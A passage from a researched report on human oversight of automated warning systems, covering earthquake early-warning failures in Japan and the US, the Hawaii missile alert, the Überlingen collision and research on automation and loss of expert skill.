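A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk. Article 14 doesn't specify whether a person must approve each decision or only be able to veto it, or limit how many cases one person may review. When a system is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

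These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Annex III doesn't list public weather warnings, but it does list systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances and fire crews, and safety components used in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AutoWARN's gust proposals therefore seem to fall outside Article 14 as long as they only advise forecasters. If a road authority used the same forecasts to close a bridge automatically, Article 14 might well apply to its system. Sepsis software sold in the EU will often count as high-risk, because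 it is usually a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for military purposes, so a missile-warning system like Petrov's would be exempt.

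## Issuing warnings with no human decision in the moment

An earthquake warning has to go out before anyone could check it. An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P waves and slower, stronger S waves, which do most of the damage. *緊急地震速報とは*, a chapter of a Japanese guidebook to the warnings, gives their speeds as about 7 and 4 kilometres per second. At those speeds, a sensor 20 kilometres from the source picks up the P waves after about three seconds, and the S waves reach a town 100 kilometres from the source after 25. Data travel much faster than either wave, so an instant warning could give the town about 22 seconds' notice of the strong shaking.

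### From the first sensor to the phone

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) runs Japan's earthquake early warning system. Its software issues forecasts, which railways, factories and app companies use, and warnings for the general public. Both depend on predicted intensity. Intensity measures how strongly the ground shakes at one place, on a scale that goes up to 7, while magnitude (M) measures the size of the whole earthquake. According to Iwaki Minpo's *１６日昼 いわき市にも「緊急地震速報」しかし取り消し…Ｍ９・９と過大推定* (2026), a public warning goes out if the software predicts an intensity of at least "5 lower" somewhere. The warning covers every area where the predicted intensity is 4 or more.

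On April 20, 2026, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off the Sanriku coast in northern Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency's monthly bulletin, *令和８年４月 地震・火山月報（防災編）* (2026), lists all 40 of the software's reports.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | A sensor detects the P waves |
| 10.8 | First report, estimating M4.7 |
| 25.3 | Thirteenth report, M7.1; the public warning goes out |
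| 31.3 | Nineteenth report, M6.7 |
| 39.3 | Twenty-fourth report, M7.0 |
| 44.5 | Twenty-ninth report, M7.5 |
| 232.0 | Last report |

By the time the warning went out, the S waves had travelled about 100 kilometres from the source, and anyone closer than that got no advance notice. The waves were moving at four kilometres per second, so if a seismologist had spent 20 seconds checking the estimate, people up to about 180 kilometres away would have got no notice either.

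The check might also have led to the wrong decision. Between 31.3 and 39.3 seconds, the predicted intensity fell below the level for a public warning, so the earthquake would have seemed to be getting smaller to a seismologist who waited for more data. The shaking eventually reached an intensity of "5 upper".

Sending an alert to phones takes more time and can use up the warning. When an M7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the American West Coast, produced its first estimate, M5.6, after 15 seconds (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*). Data from most stations arrived in under two seconds, and phones received about five million alerts. The longest warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the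 place. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* reports that messages sent through Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal system for mobile phones, often arrived after the shaking had started.

### Missed earthquakes and false alerts

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和５年４月から令和６年３月までに発表した緊急地震速報の検証* (2024) reviews every public warning since the service began in October 2007. By March 2024 the agency had issued 298, and in 60 cases (20%) the shaking stayed below intensity 4. Of 257 earthquakes that reached intensity 5 lower, 92 (36%) had no warning. Many of the early false alarms followed the great earthquake of 2011, when the software mistook several nearly simultaneous aftershocks for one large earthquake. The agency has since changed how the software locates earthquakes and added a method that predicts shaking from what nearby instruments are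 already measuring. In the last year of the review, one of 39 warnings was false, and three of 27 strong earthquakes had no warning.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) report *令和７年（2025 年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025) lists 13 public warnings for 2025, issued between 4.1 and 22.3 seconds after detection. Twelve were correct by JMA's standard, but that standard is lenient. The software must forecast a seismic intensity of at least 5 lower to issue a warning, but JMA counts the warning as correct if the shaking reaches 4. Only seven of the earthquakes reached 5 lower. Another eight reached it without a warning. Seven of those eight were near the Tokara Islands, a small chain south of Kyushu, so one swarm of earthquakes can greatly worsen a year's results.

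In *CEEWS*, Marty counts 106 correct alerts, three false alerts and eight misses in California between October 2019 and August 2024. All three false alerts were for real earthquakes that the software had put in the wrong place.

On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert warned of an M5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Phones received the alert as far away as San Francisco. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that the software had misread data from five stations. Three sent false readings because of faulty communications with the processing centres, one had a broken seismometer, and one was picking up city noise. USGS said that its safeguards were insufficient and that it was changing how the software recognises false triggers.

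A seismologist might well have approved this false alert, because the earthquake's reported size and location would not have looked absurd. A year earlier, a real M5.7 earthquake had struck 63 kilometres east of Carson City, and the system had issued a correct first message 16.3 seconds after it began (ShakeAlert, 2024).

An alert in China's Sichuan province on August 24, 2026 was wrong because an early magnitude estimate was far too high. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that a laboratory in Chengdu sent a warning of an M7.7 earthquake five seconds after an M4.7 one began. Its software lowered the estimate to 6.4 one second later and to 3.7 a second after that. Waiting two seconds would have prevented the false alarm. But off Sanriku, where the first estimates were far too low, the same wait would only have delayed the warning.

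The largest recent error came on October 16, 2026, when JMA's software warned at 12:40 pm of an M9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, with shaking of up to intensity 7 in northern Japan. The real earthquake was an M6.9 near Kamchatka, and the strongest shaking in Japan was intensity 1. The Straits Times' *Japan’s weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted* reports that 14 trams in Sapporo stopped for several minutes. Bullet trains stopped too, though their operator said the warning wasn't the direct cause. JMA cancelled the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had cancelled a public one.

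### Decisions made beforehand

When nobody approves individual alerts, people control the system mainly through its settings, most visibly the threshold for sending an alert. According to ShakeAlert (2025), Wireless Emergency Alerts go out only for earthquakes of at least M5.0, and only to places where the software expects at least light shaking (4 on the American intensity scale). In March 2026, the USGS detection system reported several earthquakes of M3.2 to M3.8 that hadn't happened. These estimates were too low to trigger loud phone alarms, and SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) notes that none followed.

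Companies and agencies that deliver the alerts can choose lower thresholds. The MyShake app sends alerts for "weak" shaking, so when an M5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026, people in Oakland got an alert for something they hardly felt, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains. The app had correctly applied a threshold that people chose earlier. A higher threshold would avoid such alerts, but *A population-based performance evaluation of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system* (2024) found that shaking thresholds of 4 and 5 left large areas with late or missed alerts in simulated M9 earthquakes off the Pacific Northwest. It also examines a remedy, alerting the whole region as soon as the software detects an M8 or larger earthquake along the coast. With suitable limits, this might leave only places close to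 the source without timely alerts.

Requiring several sensors to agree is another safeguard, but only if they fail independently. Suppose each of five sensors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading in the same minute. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five are wrong together is 1 in 10¹⁵. If three share a communications link that fails one minute in a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 10⁹, which is a million times higher. The Carson City alert came from this kind of combination.

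Requiring more than one instrument to agree before issuing a warning also causes missed warnings. On January 1, 2024, hours after a devastating earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, a smaller one reached 5 lower on Japan's seismic intensity scale. The software failed to detect its P waves because so many earthquakes were happening. The method based on measured shaking also failed, because only one instrument had exceeded the necessary level.

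The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) allows a single station to trigger a forecast so that factories can stop machinery quickly. In August 2016, a power fault at one station produced a forecast of an M9.1 earthquake. According to JMA's *緊急地震速報（予報）の利活用の進展と課題*, apps passed the forecast to the public, some trains were affected, and no cancellation went out. JMA stopped using 15 stations with similar power units until it had changed the software. Their absence could delay detection of a shallow earthquake near one of them by up to about four seconds, according to JMA's *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016).

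Engineers can also limit which readings and magnitude estimates the software accepts, and how far an early alert spreads. *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* describes a rule that keeps alerts within 100 kilometres of the epicentre for the first five seconds after detection. People close by need the alert immediately, while those farther away can wait for a better estimate. After the 2016 error, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) announced plans to reject physically impossible readings and cap the magnitude. The largest earthquake ever recorded was M9.5, yet an estimate of M9.9 got through ten years after that announcement, so the cap must have been too high, missing or broken.

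### How a safeguard disappeared

The 2026 error had a long history. In July 2020, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) warned much of central and eastern Japan about an earthquake that nobody there felt. The software had put the source in the wrong place and then used a reading from an island more than 800 kilometres from that location, which raised the magnitude estimate from 5.8 to 7.3. JMA's *緊急地震速報の緊急的な改善策の実施について* (2020) introduced a simple remedy that excludes stations more than 700 kilometres from the estimated source from the magnitude calculation.

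Engineers then left this rule out of a 2022 system update, according to Jiji Press's *緊急地震速報「震度７」誤発表、計算プログラムにミス*. A second fix in 2023 required the software to use the same location to calculate magnitude and predict shaking, but the program applied it only in part. In October 2026, the software calculated M9.9 for a place outside the warning area, then moved the source to the northern Kurils, inside the area, and predicted the shaking from there. Either fix should have prevented or greatly reduced the error if it had worked properly.

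A seismologist approving alerts would have noticed a missing safeguard when an absurd number appeared. An automatic system needs a test before each update to catch such gaps, and the natural one is to replay every past failure through the new software. Replaying the 2020 recordings in 2022 would probably have revealed the missing rule. Simulations can cover earthquakes that haven't happened yet. In *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences*, Böse, Andrews and colleagues (2023) tried 73 scenarios and suggested including 25 of them in the standard set for certifying ShakeAlert.

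Replays also show when a fix is weak. In June 2024, JMA's software estimated an M6.0 earthquake at M7.4 because it had mistaken S waves for P waves, and the warning covered far too much of the country. 野口 reports in *2024 年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および6月3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応* that the corrected software estimates M7.0 from the same data. That is still one magnitude unit too high, which means ten times the ground movement.

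Staff can also catch faults during live operation before they cause a public warning. In August 2025, the software briefly estimated an M4.6 earthquake at M6.4 because of a setting on some seabed sensors. JMA stopped using two stations that day, corrected the setting and restored them a week later, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025). Such faults can be harder to fix when the remedy is less obvious. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026) describes how, that June, the software mistook waves from an M8.2 earthquake near the Philippines for an M5.4 earthquake in northern Japan and issued a forecast. JMA began studying better ways to recognise distant earthquakes. Four months later, the distant earthquake off Kamchatka produced the M9.9 warning.

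### Taking back a false alert

On January 13, 2018, at 8:07 am, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated and published its *Report and Recommendations* that April. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer, who said he believed the threat was real, selected the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the software prompted him to confirm.

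Staff knew within about three minutes that no missile was coming. At 8:12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency had not prepared a false-alarm message or a procedure for sending one. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20. Staff then worked out which kind of alert to use, consulted federal officials and wrote the text. The correction reached phones 38 minutes after the warning, at 8:45.

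Almost all of that delay came after the agency knew about the error. Detecting the error sooner would have saved three minutes at most, while a prepared message and a clear rule about who could send it might have saved half an hour. The agency later required two people to approve an alert and wrote a correction template.

An automatic system needs the same preparations and someone on duty who can use them. During trials between 2004 and 2006, the Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled most false reports 10 to 16 seconds after issuing them. In October 2026, it took eight minutes to cancel one. Accounts differ on how long it took to cancel the Carson City alert. Fang (2025) reports several minutes in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports about an hour.

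The correction also has to travel by the same channels as the alert. Japan's cancellation made phones sound again, which frightened some people a second time, according to NOWnews' *日史上首度！氣象廳地震警報烏龍 新幹線停駛、官房長官急趕官邸*. A silent message would have been gentler, but people sheltering under a desk might not have seen it. Customers of NTT Docomo, a large phone company, never got the company's emergency message because its alert system failed, as Jiji Press' *震度７の緊急地震速報取り消し* reports. A review that examined only the false magnitude would have missed this fault, which could lead to deaths in a real earthquake.

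### Weather warnings a week ahead

Germany's weather service, DWD, is automating some warnings for events that are still days away. Nobody has to act within seconds, but new forecasts arrive too often for people to review every change.

*First Results and Evaluation of Automated Wind Gust Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that warns of gusts up to seven days ahead. It uses ensembles, which are sets of slightly different model runs whose spread indicates the uncertainty. The software calculates the probability that gusts will exceed each warning threshold at each grid point, and assigns a warning level if the probability is high enough. When a new forecast arrives, it recalculates everything and smooths the result, as DWD's thunderstorm prototype does. In the mountains it treats different elevations separately, so that a gale on a summit doesn't trigger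 a warning for the valley.

By 2026 the prototype also covered frost and rain, according to Felsberg, Königer and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Warnings*. Each hazard has its own chain of programs, which starts whenever new data arrive. The output includes context for the warning, such as the worst plausible temperature or how long the rain is expected to last.

A hypothetical office with 50 warning areas, seven days to cover and eight updates a day would have 2,800 forecasts a day to review for each hazard. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 23 hours. Forecasters could review only the changes, but then they would be relying on software to decide which changes matter.

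The evaluation so far is encouraging but limited. Felsberg and colleagues found that the extent of the gust warnings generally agreed well with observations, and that smoothing increased the probability of detection. Their summaries give no scores and no false alarm ratio. Smoothing can keep a warning in force when one forecast briefly drops it. This may catch more storms but also prolong false alarms, so a higher probability of detection alone doesn't show that the warnings got better. The 2026 prototype ran continuously and proved stable, but that doesn't show that its warnings were accurate.

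It is still a research system. Unlike AutoWARN, the chains that Felsberg and colleagues describe run from model data to warning with no approval step. They mention central monitoring of the programs but don't say whether a forecaster will be able to change or stop a warning. DWD will have to decide this before the public sees the results, because an automated warning and a forecaster's warning could give the same town different warning levels.

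### When the machine and the controller disagree

People in aviation learned from disaster that such conflicts need a rule. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If a collision seems likely within about half a minute, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

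On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the automated collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about those from TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

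Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Russian jet would have passed below the Boeing under the controller's plan and above it under TCAS's. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. In their 2004 report, Germany's accident investigators criticised the rules of the time as incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

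International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilots tell the controller they are following it, and the controller stops giving them conflicting instructions until the danger has passed. Giving priority to either TCAS or the controller would produce a single plan, but TCAS is the better choice for those seconds because it updates about once a second, faster than the controller's radar, and coordinates with the other aircraft. The controller keeps authority the rest of the time.

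A railway that automatically stops its trains for earthquakes needs a similar rule. Its dispatchers must know in advance whether to wait for an official cancellation or may restart trains if there has been no shaking. If one dispatcher restarts a line while another keeps a train standing on it, a false alarm could cause an accident.

### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose a proportion *p* of a system's alerts are correct. A person checking them stops a share *c* of the false ones, each of which would cost *F*, and never stops a correct one. The delay does harm *D* to the people who needed each correct alert. The check is worthwhile when

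(1 − *p*) × *c* × *F* > *p* × *D*.

By JMA's count, 80% of its public warnings up to March 2024 were correct. If a seismologist could stop nine in ten of the false ones, a check would be worthwhile only if

0.2 × 0.9 × *F* > 0.8 × *D*, or *F*/*D* > 4.4.

Automatic alerts are therefore clearly better here. Having a seismologist check them first would be worthwhile only if a false alarm did more than four times as much harm as delaying a correct warning. For people near the source, any delay can use up all the warning time, while most false alarms cause several minutes of fear and delay some trains. The assumption of nine in ten is also generous to the seismologist, who would have had seconds to reject the believable but false report of an earthquake near Carson City.

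For a missile alert, by contrast, if one in 100 is real, the same check is worthwhile unless delaying a real alert does about 89 times as much harm as sending a false one. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a one-minute call to the military would use little of that time. A call would also have given the officer new information, which the question on his screen did not.

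Requiring a person to confirm alerts therefore makes sense when few alerts are real, a false alarm would be very harmful, and the person has time to consult evidence the software didn't use. If any of these conditions is missing, the check may be useless or even harmful. Forecasters have enough time to review a German frost warning issued five days ahead, but there are too many such warnings, and later updates will correct most errors before a farmer does anything expensive. Forecasters would do better to check the few warnings that would close schools or empty a campsite.

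## Keeping the expert aware of the situation and in practice

If software handles the routine warnings and forecasters check only the few that would close schools or empty a campsite, they will be judging the hardest cases after hours of watching software do the rest. Automation can weaken two things they need for those cases: awareness of what the weather is doing at that moment and the skill to interpret it.

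### How people lose track

People search less when a machine searches for them. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time for polyp detection and eye gaze* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 21 people watching videos of bowel examinations, with and without software that marks polyps (growths on the bowel wall). The software spotted polyps faster than the viewers did, but the viewers were no faster with it on, and their eyes covered less of the screen. A forecaster with a ranked list of storms may similarly look at less of the radar picture.

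Marks on a screen also draw attention away from whatever they don't mark. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people search for targets hidden in a landscape while a display pointed some of them out. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. A bright tornado plume drawn on the biggest storm could similarly keep a forecaster from noticing a small circulation two counties away.

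Displays can hide the evidence a person needs. A 40% tornado probability looks the same whether it comes from strong rotation in dry air or weak rotation in very moist air, although a forecaster would expect the two storms to develop differently. SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, gives an aviation example in its training slides. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg, possibly because the crew thought they had selected a descent angle of 3.3 degrees when the autopilot was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. On the display, the two settings differed by little more than a decimal point.

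Some weather models now produce images that look almost exactly like real radar. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* that this realism can lull a forecaster into treating a simulation as fact. A 2024 trial in the Oklahoma testbed gives some support to that concern. Participants compared week-ahead forecasts from three AI models with those from the GFS, a conventional American model based on physics. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days, and they preferred it more often than it came out ahead on objective scores. McGovern suggests in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* that they liked its more realistic detail.

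Lack of recent practice takes longer to affect performance, and it affects some abilities more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Similarly, a forecaster who is out of practice would probably still be able to draw a warning polygon but have more trouble working out why a storm has turned right.

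### Freezing the simulation

People who have lost track of a situation often don't realise it, so asking them how aware they feel is a poor test. Endsley developed a more direct one. Researchers stop a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions whose answers are in the simulation's own records. A test for storm forecasters might include these:

| Level of awareness | Question during the freeze |
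|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which storms have stronger rotation than they did on the last scan? |
| Understanding | Which storm is the greatest danger to people at this moment? |
| Anticipating | Which town will that storm reach next, and when? |

The researchers then compare the share of correct answers at different levels of automation. One objection is that the pauses disturb the work, which also came up in the dispute over the nuclear control room. Endsley found no measurable effect on pilots' performance in simulated air combat, but a forecaster following ten storms might find it harder to resume work after a pause. Another objection is that a blank screen makes the questions a test of memory, and someone who knows where to find a storm's speed may have no reason to remember it. Some researchers therefore leave the screen on and measure how quickly people answer.

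Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used awareness questions to study why people struggle when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that reaches its advice by applying stored rules. There were five levels of automation:

| Level | Who makes the decision |
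|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing a recommendation |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoes it |
| Full automation | The system alone |

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had been using automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually throughout, and slower decisions were associated with lower awareness of the situation. Awareness was lowest under full automation, and keeping some control over the decisions reduced the loss of awareness.

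Participants could still report the basic facts of the journey, but they understood less of what those facts meant for their decisions. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because people who had stopped looking at the screen would have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris conclude that the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Similarly, a forecaster who has been approving proposals could know that a storm has a 60% probability and is moving northeast without having worked out that it will reach an outdoor concert before the crowd can leave.

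A later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), complicates this account. Thirty people dealt with targets moving across a display. The researchers split the job into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then gave different combinations of these tasks to the computer. The automation occasionally failed.

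When the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen option, but this also made their recovery worse when the automation failed. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, people had less workload and were more aware of the situation, possibly because they had more time to watch the display, but their overall performance was only slightly better.

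So automation's effect on forecasters' awareness depends on which task the software takes over and what people do with the time it frees. The meta-analysis on degrees of automation found a modest tendency for awareness to fall as automation increases, but an office can't assume that every increase will have this effect. Participants in both experiments did unfamiliar tasks for a short time. The results are evidence that awareness can fall during a single shift, but they provide little evidence about what happens to an experienced forecaster's skills over ten years.

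### Snellman's warning

Forecasters were arguing about whether automation would erode their skills long before the current AI models. Leonard Snellman, who ran the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's western region, gave the best-known warning at a conference in January 1977. *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) described forecasters who came to work, accepted the computer's forecast, put it into words and went home without using their own knowledge of meteorology. Snellman called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

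The computer forecasts came from numerical weather models and from Model Output Statistics (MOS), which uses past errors and local records to turn a model's output into a forecast for a particular place. Snellman had no objection to this guidance, and credited computer models with large improvements since the late 1950s. He objected to managers who wanted forecasters to concentrate on the first few hours and leave the rest to the computer. He also thought the incentives were wrong, because forecasters who departed from the guidance usually got criticism when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right. This makes accepting the guidance the safe choice, even for a forecaster who could improve it.

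Snellman's evidence that forecasts were getting worse was weak. The national centre's 30-hour charts stopped improving after 1969, but this may have been because forecasters were contributing less, or because the models had stopped improving and people had reached the limit of what they could add. Scores for Chicago fell slightly for six years and then rose for two, and Snellman noted that more information was needed to interpret them.

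The western region's response is more informative. From December 1975, it scored each office's rain probabilities against the MOS probabilities for the same places and sent every office a weekly ranking. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance and it rains, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the error is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and the ranking used

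improvement = (MOS score − forecaster's score) ÷ MOS score.

An office scoring 0.09 where MOS scored 0.10 would therefore have improved on the guidance by 10%.

In the first winter of the programme, the region's forecasters produced their best public rain probabilities to date. Their advantage over the guidance had been shrinking, but for the later parts of the forecast it grew larger than ever before. This compares only one winter with earlier ones, and that year's weather may have made the guidance easier to improve on. If the programme did cause the gain, the forecasters had stopped using their skill rather than lost it. They recovered within months once someone was scoring their forecasts, and a real loss of skill would presumably take longer to reverse.

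Snellman also found that the official scoring method missed some of what forecasters added. In airport forecasts from March to September 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of cases with cloud below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS, yet the official method rated the two about equal. Forecasters may have caught more low cloud partly by predicting it more often, so a fair comparison would also count false alarms. But an office deciding whether people still add anything should score the dangerous cases separately.

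### Forecaster or communicator

Stuart and colleagues, a group of 18 meteorologists and a cognitive-systems engineer, took up the same question in 2022 after a series of webinars and panel discussions. They reject the idea of "human versus machine" and argue that the two depend on each other, because people must correct computers when the computers' representation of the world is wrong. For example, a model may produce unrealistic output for an extreme event if its training data contained few or no similar events. To recognise such output, forecasters need to stay expert in mesoanalysis, the detailed study of weather on the scale of a few counties.

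But Stuart and colleagues also expect forecasters to spend more time helping emergency managers and other users make decisions, which may become their most important job. As the guidance gets more accurate, they think forecasters will probably edit it only for high-impact events. Snellman had regarded the drift from meteorologist to communicator as a symptom of the disease. He had also anticipated the plan to use forecasters only in critical situations, and compared it to asking an athlete to perform under pressure without ever practising.

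The disagreement is about whether people can keep a skill they seldom use. If training can preserve it, there is little harm in letting software produce most forecasts while people explain them. Otherwise, the forecaster who steps in on the worst day of the year will be out of practice. Stuart and colleagues recommend continual training and regular feedback, but their article is professional opinion and doesn't test whether training is enough. Most of them also have a stake in the answer because they work in or teach the profession whose future they discuss, and so does Snellman.

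Their advice on feedback differs too. Snellman's region ranked offices against each other every week, and he believed the competition made people care more about quality. Stuart and colleagues want individual results to stay private and have no professional consequences, with anonymous totals for the office. A region could reasonably do both, comparing offices openly and keeping each forecaster's record private. Ranking individuals would give them a reason to avoid difficult cases or copy the guidance.

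### What forecasters want to know about AI guidance

For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters about experimental AI guidance between October 2021 and July 2023. They asked 16 about guidance for severe storms and 13 about guidance for coastal fog. They chose offices and job types at random within regions that get those hazards. They told 17 forecasters from the start that the guidance used AI, and called it "new guidance" with the other 12 until the end of the interview.

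None of the 12 forecasters thought less of the guidance after learning that it came from AI, and some became more enthusiastic. Several said they cared mainly about how well a product's past forecasts had matched the weather and whether it helped with the forecasts they found hard. Others wanted to know more about AI guidance than they would about a conventional model, particularly what data it had been trained on and whether there was enough. One forecaster who had studied machine learning at graduate school thought it especially important to know where the training data came from. A model trained mainly on storms from the Great Plains might miss the weaker, faster-developing tornadoes of another region.

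According to McGovern's slides, the forecasters also worried that AI would miss rare and extreme events, that people would rely on it beyond the conditions it was trained for, and that forecasters would get less hands-on experience. Some worried about losing their jobs. Later interviewees had used more AI products but attached more conditions to their support, so familiarity didn't simply make people more trusting.

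To meet the needs forecasters described, a new product should come with its record on past events, including extreme ones, and a plain description of the places, seasons and kinds of storm in its training data. Forecasters also need time with it. Drawing on the interviews and related research, McGovern describes how they first get an overview of new guidance, then study it away from live forecasting, and then watch how it behaves during real weather, sometimes going back and forth between these stages. An office that introduces a product in April and expects forecasters to judge it correctly during a tornado outbreak in May has skipped most of this process.

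These needs apply to other forecasting guidance as well as AI. In *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) surveyed participants in a 2021 testbed experiment and found few differences between how they judged machine-learning products and how they judged other guidance. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed in which factors mattered most to them, so developers can't rely on their own sense of what users need.

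Interviews and surveys are limited because people may not behave as they say they would. Wirz and colleagues also point out that forecasters who opposed AI may have declined to take part or kept their opinions to themselves. Forecasters' fear of losing hands-on experience isn't evidence that they are losing skill.

### Skill before and after AI

The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021. From then on, doctors used the AI for only some examinations, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months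 before and the three months after its introduction.

| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about six of every 100 people they examined, or about a fifth of those in whom they would previously have found one. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

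But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and other things may have changed at the same time. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection software usually helps doctors find more adenomas, but the bottom row of the table shows that doctors using it found fewer than they had earlier without it. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or something else lowered detection in all the examinations.

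Three months is also a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may have kept the ability but become less thorough after getting used to the software searching with them. This would still harm patients, but reminders and feedback might restore thoroughness quickly, as the weekly rankings seem to have done for Snellman's forecasters, whereas lost knowledge would need retraining.

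For forecasters, researchers have established much less:

| Part of the claim | Evidence from forecasters |
|---|---|
| Some forecasters pass guidance on without adding anything | Snellman and others observed it, but gave no count |
| Their forecasts get worse as a result | Small declines in two old records, with other plausible causes |
| Forecasters worry about losing experience | Interviews confirm it |
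| Their unaided skill falls after long use of automation | None of the work described here measures it; the inference comes from doctors and pilots |
| Regular manual work would prevent the loss | An inference from the same evidence |

An office shouldn't tell its staff that AI has been shown to deskill forecasters, but it has good reason to check whether this is happening. Several routines for keeping people involved take little enough effort that the office can adopt them before it knows the answer.

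### Analysing first

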